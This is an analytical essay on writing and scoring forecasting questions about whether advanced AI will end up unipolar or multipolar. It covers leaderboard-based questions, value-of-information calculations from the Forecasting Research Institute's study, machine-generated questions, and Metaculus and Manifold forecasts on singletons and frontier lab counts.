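> Will any developer lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for at least 180 consecutive days from 1 January to 31 December 2027? The leader on a given day is the developer of the model with the highest ECI score among all models released by the end of that day. If two developers have the same score, the one that was already leading keeps the lead. The answer depends on the point estimates, version release dates and developer names in Epoch AI's public ECI table as it stands on 31 January 2028, even if confidence intervals overlap. If Epoch has replaced the ECI with an index that it describes as the successor, that index applies. Google and Google DeepMind count as one developer. If Epoch names several developers for a model, the first one counts. Developers that merge count as one from the day the merger is complete. A model that becomes unavailable after its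 release keeps its score and its place. If Epoch has not updated the table since 30 September 2027, the question resolves the same way as the companion question on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If the companion question is void, so is this one. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

With this wording, the question would have resolved "no" for 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other, and "yes" for 2025, when OpenAI led for most of the year. A reader of the scenario would probably give the same answers. A "yes" for 2027 would count against the claim that no developer holds the lead for long.

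One weakness of this wording is that the question would resolve no if a developer led for 170 days, lost first place for a week and then led for another 170. An author worried about this could add a companion question about the share of days the most frequent leader spent in first place.

### A version that resolves on another source

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which doesn't always agree with Epoch's index. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) noted that the top two models on Epoch's index that month were Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

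The second version of the question relies on monthly readings, which a later change to the index cannot undo. Globaia used the Artificial Analysis index for its own chart until November 2026, then dropped it because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. A question that reconstructs a whole year from one final table would fail in the same way, so naming a different source in the first question would not work.

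> Will the same developer have the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at seven or more consecutive month-end readings in 2027? The question's author saves a copy of the public leaderboard on the last day of each month from January to December 2027, or on the first day it is available again if the site is down. Each reading uses the version of the index shown on that day, and later versions do not change it. Scores count as published, even if some of a model's answers came from a fallback model. If two developers share the top score, the one that led at the previous reading keeps the lead. At the first reading, the developer whose model came out earlier has the lead. Developers that merge count as one from the day the merger is complete. If Artificial Analysis shows no leaderboard for a whole month, that reading is skipped. If more than two readings are missing,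 the question is void. Forecasts close on 31 December 2026.

The sentence about fallback models comes from Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests. Testers could either pass these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark the task as failed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index.

Seven month-end readings span about six months, matching the 180 days in the first version. In Epoch's data for earlier years, monthly readings give the same answers as daily ones. OpenAI led at four consecutive readings in 2024 and at seven in 2025, from April to October. Monthly readings can miss a short lead, however. Google led for 22 days in spring 2025, including the last day of March, but if that lead had begun a week later, no monthly reading would have recorded it.

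### How questions fail

A benchmark can become a poor measure of ability before the question's resolution date. AI developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to compare their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September 2026. Globaia still charted a best score of 83% in November, so a question about the top score at the end of the year could resolve easily, but the answer would be poor evidence of how well the models program.

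Sometimes a question's threshold has already been passed. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question about the year in which a model would first reach 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% on the Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge, a set of visual puzzles. By November 2026, according to Globaia, the best score was 98.5%, so only the 100% threshold would still work in a new question.

A statistical agency can reword a survey question, and the new wording alone can change the resulting figure. The US Census Bureau reworded the AI question in its regular survey of businesses in November 2025.

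A fourth failure is a question that is easy to write but has an almost certain answer. Bosse and colleagues found that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to "no", because such institutions move slowly.

Questions about obscure events can fail because nobody can confirm that the event didn't happen. Everyone would have heard of a US attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there hasn't been one. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that five names have not been added to a sanctions list, and Bosse and colleagues found that their AI resolvers got such a question wrong. A question about the lead on the ECI avoids this problem as long as Epoch keeps its table up to date, because the table covers the whole year, including the months when nothing changed.

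## Experiments on generating informative questions

A question can resolve cleanly without helping to predict the outcome a forecaster cares about. Whether one developer leads the ECI for 180 days in 2027 will have a definite answer, but nobody has measured how much that answer should change an estimate of the chance of a singleton. The most thorough attempt to measure the informativeness of AI questions, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), considers a different outcome, human extinction caused by AI. The study, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tested whether interviews with experts lead to more informative questions than the popular ones on forecasting platforms.

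### From interviews to questions

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would change the probability of a final outcome. It starts with a forecaster's current estimate, and each branch gives the new estimate if a particular event does or doesn't happen. In the FRI study, the final outcome was the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term forecasting questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then thought of events that would raise it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewee picked the best event, added detail to it and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened. Most interviewees repeated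 this for two later dates. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The interviewees did not have to write resolvable questions. One suggested a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of an important part of their lives. FRI's question writers turned this into a list of thresholds, such as AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Meeting any of them would count as a yes. The writers also changed thresholds that would have made an answer nearly certain.

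The interviews yielded 75 questions, too many to rate carefully. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each, while five people who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. Thirteen questions then received a careful rating, for which FRI suggested about 20 minutes per question. The researchers had picked two of the 13 at random from the lower-ranked questions to check the screening. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers chose mainly because they had many participants.

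### Calculating the value of information

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their probability for the final outcome. The calculation needs the forecaster's current probability of the outcome, q, the probability of the indicator event, P(c), and the probability of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The size of each change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the probability moves from q to p, the divergence is

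D(p, q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by how likely each is:

VOI = P(c) × D(p if yes, q) + (1 − P(c)) × D(p if no, q)

The most informative question possible would reveal the outcome itself. Its VOI equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is now:

Maximum VOI = −q × log₂(q) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

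McCaslin and colleagues mostly report VOI as a percentage of this maximum, so that they can compare people who start with very different probabilities.

The same calculation works for polarity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 33% probability to a singleton and a 20% probability to an indicator event, such as one government taking control of all its country's leading labs. If the event happens, the forecaster would raise the probability of a singleton to 60%.

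1. The probability of a singleton if the event doesn't happen follows from the other three. The event and a singleton occur together with probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. That leaves 0.33 − 0.12 = 0.21 for a singleton without the event. Dividing by the 0.80 probability of no event gives 26.25%.
2. If the event happens, the probability moves from 33% to 60%. The divergence is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.33) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.67), or about 0.220 bits.
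3. If it doesn't happen, the probability moves from 33% to 26.25%, a divergence of about 0.015 bits.
4. The weighted average is 0.20 × 0.220 + 0.80 × 0.015, or about 0.056 bits.
5. The maximum for a 33% probability is about 0.915 bits, so the question has about 6.2% of the maximum VOI.

This is low, even though the event would nearly double the probability of a singleton, because the event probably won't happen and the forecaster would still be unsure if it did. If the event had a 2% probability and still raised the probability of a singleton to 60%, the question's VOI would be only about 0.5% of the maximum. The percentage doesn't depend on the unit, because changing the base of the logarithm multiplies the VOI and its maximum by the same factor.

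Forecasters can easily give numbers that contradict each other. If the forecaster above had given the event a 60% probability instead of 20%, the probability of the event and a singleton occurring together would be 36%, which is more than the 33% for a singleton overall. The FRI survey asked people to revise such answers. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to keep inconsistent forecasts, because a change of mind while thinking about an event suggests that the event is informative. Molly also warns against indicators that overlap with the outcome. "Will a single agency govern the world by 2040?" would score very well as an indicator of a singleton, but only because it repeats the question.

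A high VOI doesn't guarantee that a question is useful for a decision. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models find informative questions, points out that measures of uncertainty and measures of decision quality can rank the same questions differently. Suppose a second indicator has a 50% probability, and would move the forecaster's probability of a singleton from 33% to 47% if it happened and to 19% if it didn't. Its VOI is about 7.2% of the maximum, higher than the first indicator's. But if a government would act only when the probability of a singleton passed 50%, the first indicator could change its decision and the second could not.

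### What the forecasters found informative

On average, the seven interview-based questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the six popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

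The table shows some of the scores as percentages of the maximum VOI.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
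| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI arms race has no dominant actor | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| AI systems buy goods and services autonomously | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| Platform question: an AI passes a specified Turing test | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Platform question: AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The ninefold advantage is weaker evidence for the interviews than it looks. Most of the interview-based questions had been screened for informativeness, partly by the same superforecasters who later rated them, while the platform questions had been chosen only for popularity. A fairer test would have compared the best of 75 interview-based questions with the best of 75 platform questions.

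Individual answers also had a large effect on the averages. The question about AI locking people out ranked first among the 2030 questions because of one superforecaster, whose answers gave it a score of 25% of the maximum. This person gave the event a 0.5% probability but, if it happened, would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven scores average about 0.5% of the maximum. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

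The superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and people have little practice judging such small numbers. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, two of them raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five in the follow-up didn't change theirs, but the group's average rose to 0.94%.

Eleven experts also rated questions, with four to six answering each one. On average they gave extinction a 16.8% probability. They rated only two of the platform questions, so there is no expert equivalent of the ninefold figure. One of those two ranked third of the 13 questions they saw. The question about autonomous purchasing, which the researchers had picked at random from the low-ranked half, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. This suggests that the people who ranked questions on the experts'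 behalf were poor at predicting what the experts would find informative.

The direction of a change can depend on the wording. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked why the experts expected a warning shot to raise the risk, when it might push governments to act. FRI replied that the sample was very small, and that a similar group in another FRI project thought deadly or very costly warning shots would lower the risk. Indicators of polarity could have the same problem, since a lab that pulls far ahead might provoke its rivals or a government into stopping it.

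McCaslin and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that people can make accurate conditional forecasts, or accurate forecasts decades ahead. Their first questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers could ask the forecasters whether their views had changed as much as they predicted. The method also takes a lot of work. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions. The researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

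### Machine-written questions

Language models can do much of this work. Bosse and colleagues built a system for writing questions at the company FutureSearch and published it in January 2026. They gave it 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, a model that could search the web proposed up to seven rough questions, and another added exact resolution criteria, which produced 14,073 questions in total. Other models then rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and resolvability. Bosse and colleagues kept only those with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

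After the questions' dates had passed, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. The researchers estimated that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the models resolved about 95% correctly. Both estimates come from the random sample of 100 questions that the expert checked by hand. Three of those questions should have been void, and the models got four wrong.

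The rates are slightly lower than 97% and 96% because the researchers used a statistical method that in effect adds one success and one failure to the sample. The void rate is then (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%, and the error rate is 5/102, or 4.9%. The sample was too small for precise estimates, with 95% intervals of 1.1% to 8.4% for the void rate and 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate. The first interval extends past the historical rate on Metaculus, so the evidence that the machine-written questions are more reliable is modest. These questions also covered less than three months, so their sources had little time to disappear.

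The models voided only five of the 1,499 questions, although the hand-checked sample suggests that more than 40 should have been voided. This would be a serious flaw in questions about polarity, where a missing source may itself be a sign that one actor has pulled ahead. An automated resolver that gave a confident answer anyway would hide that sign.

Bosse and colleagues also came close to testing informativeness against real events. For 500 of the questions, a model wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. Models then researched and forecast the subquestions before giving a final forecast on the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The gain may have come from the extra research rather than good subquestions, and some of that research took place two days later than the original research.

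*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) builds on FutureSearch's tools with a 13-stage pipeline that turns research papers into forecasting questions. A model reads each paper in chunks and proposes ten questions per chunk, and the pipeline keeps the best two from each chunk. Later stages filter the questions, add resolution criteria, look for ambiguities and loopholes, and estimate probabilities. The pipeline produced 16 final questions from six sources on cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI research and AI governance. Running it on all six costs about $15 to $30, far less than FRI's interviews would.

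Hillebrandt has not validated the pipeline. Its questions have deadlines in late 2027, so there are no outcomes yet to compare with its forecasts. He has posted six of the questions on Manifold, where human traders can bet against the pipeline's probabilities. The pipeline also doesn't calculate VOI. Instead, a model scores each question from 0 to 100 on importance, neglectedness and tractability, and on whether the outcome would come soon, suddenly and without warning. Suddenness and lack of warning make up 20% of the score, and a question about a slow decline in labour's share of income would score lower on these.

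Bosse and colleagues left conditional questions, such as whether an outcome would follow if a policy were adopted, for future work. Hillebrandt's pipeline accepts any text, but none of the sources he used is a scenario, and he notes that papers with few concrete predictions yield fewer questions. Economy-wide scenarios such as *Gradual Disempowerment* would probably yield fewer questions for the same reason. No published system appears to start from written scenarios and check whether the resulting questions would have different answers under different scenarios.

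Some evidence suggests that models can write informative questions. In what Molly calls a very small tournament at the Manifest 2023 event, her collaborators and attendees tried a version of GPT-3.5 trained to suggest indicators for hard questions, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Participants rated its suggestions and one another's without knowing which were which, and on average found the model's more informative. *CruxBench* tests this ability more directly, by measuring whether models can identify useful future information before the final outcome is known.

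### Questions about polarity

One of FRI's interviewees suggested an arms race "in which no one actor comes out as clearly dominant". The question writers turned this into a question that resolves yes if either of two sets of conditions is met by 2030. In the first, the US and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI research, researchers in the two countries collaborate much less, and the smaller economy is at least 70% the size of the larger one. In the second, global private investment in AI reaches 0.5% of world output, and the second most valuable technology company is worth at least 70% as much as the most valuable.

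The superforecasters gave this a 39% probability but thought it would make almost no difference to the risk of extinction, so its VOI was only 0.26% of the maximum. That score does not show that the question is a poor indicator of polarity, since the forecasters were not asked about a singleton.

The wording would cause problems, though. Two technology companies could have similar market values while only one built advanced AI. A "no" could also mean that spending was too low, even if power was evenly spread. Another interviewee imagined many independent labs building very intelligent systems without huge investments. This is closer to the multipolar case, but FRI's writers never finished a question about it.

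None of these studies measures how well a question separates multipolar from unipolar outcomes. One could adapt FRI's survey by asking forecasters whether a singleton will emerge by a given date, instead of asking about extinction. Their probabilities would also be less extreme. At a probability of 33%, the maximum value of information (VOI) is about 0.915 bits, compared with about 0.025 bits at 0.25%, the superforecasters' probability of extinction.

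VOI would still only measure how much forecasters expect a question's answer to change their minds. If they all wrongly believed that a shrinking number of labs leads to a singleton, a question about the number of labs would score well. Their belief couldn't be checked against past outcomes, because there has never been a singleton.

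## Tournaments and expert panels that have used scenario questions

Metaculus users have been estimating the chance of a singleton since November 2023, a question FRI never asked its forecasters. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) gives a multipolar world as the alternative. In October 2024, 54 forecasters put the probability of a singleton at 50%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 17% to 74%. By November 2025, 59 forecasters put it at 33%.

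The published figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, according to Metaculus's FAQ. The 17-point fall could have come from the five newcomers, from earlier forecasters who changed their minds, or from old forecasts losing weight. The forecasters initially disagreed so widely that the fall is weak evidence of any new insight into polarity.

### What would count as a singleton

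The question's title uses Bostrom's word, but its criteria are about economic output. It resolves yes if, within five years of the deployment of the first transformative AI, more than half of world output "can be attributed to the single most powerful AI system". To count as transformative, AI must raise economic growth to 20–30% a year. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted these criteria in an online discussion when the forecast was 45%, and took that forecast as support for the view that nobody can justifiably rule out a multipolar outcome.

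Forecasters have to guess what "attributed" means. Suppose companies everywhere depend on one lab's model and pay the lab 3% of world output in fees, but output would fall by 60% if the model disappeared. The question resolves yes if the resolver counts the output that would be lost, and no if the resolver counts only the lab's revenue.

The phrase "single most powerful AI system" is also hard to apply. Labs often sell a cheaper model alongside their strongest one. If the cheaper model did most of the world's work, the answer would be no, even if the same lab owned both and had no serious rival. If the most powerful system were an open-weight model that people around the world downloaded and ran themselves, the answer could be yes even though nobody was in charge of it.

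The singleton question's dates add to the uncertainty. It closes to forecasts in January 2035 and should resolve in January 2050. Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) has a median of February 2039 and an upper quartile of May 2058. By these figures, forecasting will probably end before transformative AI exists, and there is more than a one-in-four chance that it still won't exist when the singleton question resolves.

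The passage Pfau quotes doesn't specify how the question resolves if transformative AI doesn't arrive early enough to settle it, and the meaning of the 33% forecast depends on that rule. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives in time. If the question resolves no without it, a 33% forecast implies a 55% chance of a singleton given that transformative AI arrives in time (0.33 / 0.60). If the question is voided instead, 33% is already the chance given that arrival.

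The growth condition could also delay the start of the five-year period. In October 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus expected world GDP to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI arrives, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. If they are right, AGI could be in use for years without counting as transformative.

Manifold's differently worded question, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, had a much higher forecast, at 64%. It asks whether one superintelligence will be alone for long enough to become a singleton, which is closer to Bostrom's meaning than a share of output is. But its author will resolve it by personal judgement, and traders have argued about what counts as a superintelligence. One trader warned that if being far more intelligent in a single domain were enough, the author would have to make ad hoc exceptions to exclude current AIs.

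### Five years after AGI

In July 2024, Metaculus held a "focus week" on what the world might look like five years after AGI. Will Aldred's *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* explained that the leaders of AGI companies seemed deliberately vague about how much power their companies would have. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) collected 33 questions, which assume, unless otherwise stated, that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. Many are about living standards, including poverty, employment, inequality and deaths from infectious disease.

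Two of the questions are closely related to polarity. The forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) fell from 7% with 54 forecasters to 3% with 58 on the later Metaculus page. The forecast for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) fell from 10% to 6%, with 59 forecasters at the later figure, which appears on the page of its author, will_aldred.

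These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a 33% chance of a singleton. The forecasts could all be right if most singletons came from governments, or from AI systems that no company controlled. But forecasters also gave an 87% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. The questions use different definitions and attracted different people, which may explain much of the gap. Pfau also considered Metaculus's forecasts about extinction inconsistent across questions.

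The "five years after AGI" questions are due to resolve on 1 January 2036. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, which put the five-year mark in 2038. By October, the median had moved to November 2030, which put it in November 2035, just before the deadline. If the series uses the same definition of AGI, there is still a substantial chance that the questions will be due before five years have passed since AGI.

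Other Metaculus questions cover parts of the polarity problem, such as the number of frontier labs, the location of the world's AI computing power, or the year a government might launch a national AGI project. The table gives the latest forecasts found for each.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI result in a singleton (as opposed to a multipolar world)? | 33% | 59 | Due 2050 |
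| Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy? | 3% | 58 | Due 2036 |
| Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power? | 6% | 59 | Due 2036 |
| How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025? | 5.56 | 52 | Count at the end of 2025 |
| Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027? | 81% | 37 | Yes, February 2024 |
| US share of AI computing performance on 1 January 2028 | 64.4% | 122 | Depends on 2028 data |
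| When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched? | February 2028 | 91 | On launch |
| Annual revenue run rate of the top two AI labs above $1 trillion in 2030 | 70% | 9 | Depends on 2030 data |

Of these questions, only Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) has a known answer. It opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved yes five weeks later, almost three years before its deadline. Because a Chinese developer could pass the threshold so quickly, the question was of little use for finding out whether China would stay close to the leaders.

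The revenue question measures the size of the market better than its concentration. Its title doesn't make clear whether the two labs must pass $1 trillion together or separately. Under either reading, the answer could be yes whether the two labs had no rivals or ten of nearly the same size.

### A workshop that began with scenarios

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, held a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that varied in the speed of AI progress, the related question of unipolarity or multipolarity, and the amount of cooperation between labs and between countries.

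In the most clearly unipolar scenario, "Gatekeeper", an international non-governmental organisation controls the only superintelligent AI, and a global agency prevents anyone from building a rival. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", which is multipolar, competing companies develop many powerful systems, people hand over more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly improves a system that is weaker than the existing AGI but less constrained, and humanity is extinct by 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society stops AI development at about the level of GPT-5.

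The experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers ranked them and wrote questions related to the top twenty or so. This is the closest any of these projects came to going all the way from scenario to forecast. But most of the questions were about policies. For some, participants estimated how likely a policy would be after a particular event, and for others, how likely a dangerous development would be with or without the policy. For example, they gave a 10% chance that the US would restrict computing power by 2025, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. These estimates don't show how a restriction should change the probability of "Gatekeeper" relative to "Accelerando, Diminuendo".

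Workshop participants did forecast the number of competitors. An actor counted as at the forefront if it had done a training run using at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI. The median forecast was four actors, with quartiles of two and seven, so participants gave at most about a one-in-four chance to a single actor. The workshop's definition is narrower than the one in the list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, under which a lab with 3% of the leader's computing power would also count. A field of four could still end in a singleton, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model showed.

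Another forecast from the workshop points to a much more crowded field. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront in 2030, rising to 68% if governments restricted computing power, because some reasoned that the top labs could not then race ahead. Both sets of forecasts could be right if the field shrank before transformative AI arrived, but only five or six people answered each question on average, so the difference may be due to who answered. The organisers rated the forecasts' resilience as low to moderate.

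### Questions written from published scenarios

Metaculus has also hosted questions based on two sets of published scenarios, one of which is the Foresight Institute's d/acc and Tool AI scenarios. In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of AGI's benefits from powerful but controllable systems with limited agency. Foresight offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. A Foresight representative invited an Effective Altruism Forum reader to repeat on Metaculus a point about how people might live off capital instead of wages, since the prize was meant to bring out such perspectives. A comment prize can reward good arguments long before a question resolves, but it doesn't reward accurate forecasts.

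The AI 2027 series covers AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. These subjects follow the scenario's plot, in which one company leads and two governments become increasingly involved, so the series suits a unipolar story. The scenario's authors contributed to the questions. Foresight's scenarios focus more on what AI is for and how society organises itself around it. The Five Years After AGI series has no plot, which may be why its subjects range from GDP to mind uploading.

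The size of the lead in AI is a natural subject for questions about AI 2027. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) is about the US lead on several AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027, but only 11 people had made a forecast.

A Manifold market breaks AI 2027 into claims that traders can bet on separately. At one point, traders gave a 70% chance that the leading US company would have $45 billion in revenue in 2026, a 28% chance that a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would appear by the end of 2025, and a 9% chance that the Chinese Communist Party would nationalise AI research.

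The market's author had to clarify what "revenue" meant. When a company is growing fast, the definition can change how the question resolves. If monthly sales rose steadily from $2 billion in January to $5 billion in December, the year's revenue would be $42 billion, below the threshold. Multiplying December's sales by twelve would give $60 billion, well above it.

Two choices make the market less useful for judging polarity. First, it defines OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, as whichever US company is leading at the time, so the revenue claim could come true even if the lead changed hands, which never happens in the scenario. Second, it leaves out claims that nobody could resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research, even though such a model could be what gives the leader its advantage. Most of the scenario's claims could therefore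 score well while its unipolar part went untested.

### Earlier lists and five possible worlds

An earlier attempt to turn broad ideas about AI into questions was *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list by the research firm Arb Research. It sorted questions by importance and by whether they suited forecasting tournaments, rough estimates, longer research or data collection. A separate label marked questions that might be unresolvable, which Arb suggested giving to a hired group of forecasters. Arb conceded that the boundary between these and the tournament questions was "fairly arbitrary", and its proposed resolution council would move some questions from one group to the other.

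One of the possibly unresolvable questions is how long it will take, after someone creates an AI that could automate 65% of current labour, for an equally capable model to be available as free, open-source software. This gap matters for polarity, and the question is among those rated most important on the list. Answering it requires knowing both what a model could automate and what companies had used it for. Metaculus later based its *Future of AI* series (2024) on the list, with an end date in 2048 and questions on frontier models, lab safety teams and the EU's AI Act. Forecasters have since worked on a question about how many newly founded labs will become leading labs before 2030.

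The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described five possible AI worlds, and Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* asked forecasters to divide their probability between them. The forecasts changed considerably as the number of forecasters on Metaculus grew from 195 to 220. The table compares both with a market on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

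| World | Metaculus, 195 forecasters | Metaculus, 220 forecasters | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle: AI has no huge impact | 29.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Futurama: great benefits, and civilisation recognisably continues | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia: great harm, and civilisation recognisably continues | 19.2% | 22.9% | 9% |
| Singularia: autonomous AI acts like benevolent gods | 12.8% | 19.9% | 38% |
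| Paperclipalypse: AI causes extinction or something similar | 7.7% | 18.1% | 7% |

None of the five worlds specifies whether AI is unipolar or multipolar. Futurama could have one dominant company or fifty competing ones, and a singleton could be behind either Singularia or Paperclipalypse. The forecasting question is relevant here mainly because it shows how people treat very distant outcomes. The Manifold market resolves in 2150, when the site's moderators will vote based on their opinions. Its description suggests that Metaculus's date of 2050 may be too early for a correct answer, but that both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit. Manifold's low price for extinction is also hard to interpret, because a trader who bet on it correctly would not be alive to use the winnings.

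### Few forecasters and little reward

Forecasters mostly answer questions that resolve soon or concern the arrival of AGI. In June 2026, 109 people on Metaculus had forecast the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for the end of August, and about 1,900 had forecast the date of the first general AI system. Only three had forecast whether any of a list of AI companies would be nationalised before 2030, an event that could end a multipolar trajectory.

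Long waits for resolution reduce the reward for accurate forecasts. Suppose the singleton question were a market where a share cost 33 cents in late 2025 and paid a dollar in 2050 if the answer was yes. A trader convinced that the true probability was 60% would expect to turn 33 cents into 60. Over 24 years, that is a return of about 2.5% a year, so even if the trader were right, a savings account paying 3% would be a better investment.

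Tournament rules can remove the reward for accurate long-range forecasts. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) included questions that resolved after the tournament ended, usually more than two years ahead. Forecasts on these questions didn't affect a participant's score or ranking, although the organisers thought the questions might be the most important ones. The organisers still recorded the forecasts, and they offered a separate prize for the best written analyses of AI's long-term future. The record can eventually show who was right, but until the questions resolve, there is no way to identify the forecasters with the best long-range judgement.

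Vague wording adds to the noise. Going by his impressions as a user, Pfau guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions, and two thirds of Manifold's, were ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than ten percentage points. For example, some benchmark questions don't specify whether a model may search the web or take the majority answer from several attempts. His threshold is useful for judging the singleton question, where the implied probability moved from 33% to 55% solely because of how a world without transformative AI was treated.

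Metaculus uses conditional pairs to connect a distant question to an earlier one. Forecasters answer the distant question twice, once assuming that the earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Twelve people used a pair to forecast when AIs would be able to develop AI software. Their median was July 2028 if the US restricted computing power before 2026 and April 2027 if it didn't, so they expected restrictions to cause a delay of about 15 months. The US imposed no such restrictions, and Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed them.

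Another pair, from Metaculus (2023), conditions the date of the first weakly general AI on whether a frontier lab exists in China before 2026. The condition is about polarity, and if the outcome had been the singleton question instead of a date, the pair would have shown whether forecasters thought a Chinese frontier lab made a singleton less likely, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional trees to collect the same kind of judgement about extinction. Only one side of a pair can be scored, because the other depends on a condition that wasn't met.

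## Data on the number of frontier developers and on market concentration

Forecasters need to agree on what a frontier lab is before they can settle whether China has one or how many exist worldwide. Different definitions give counts from three to fourteen developers. Market concentration raises a similar problem, because the same industry can look crowded or nearly monopolised depending on which firms are included and what their shares measure.

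### Counting by training compute

Lawmakers usually define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies had models above this threshold. California, New York and Illinois use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

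The number of frontier developers rises almost automatically if a fixed compute threshold defines them. The economist Anton Korinek reported in *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that the compute behind frontier models had grown about 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about 20 months. A lab that always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore crosses any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader, which raises the count even though the ratio between the two labs' compute has not changed.

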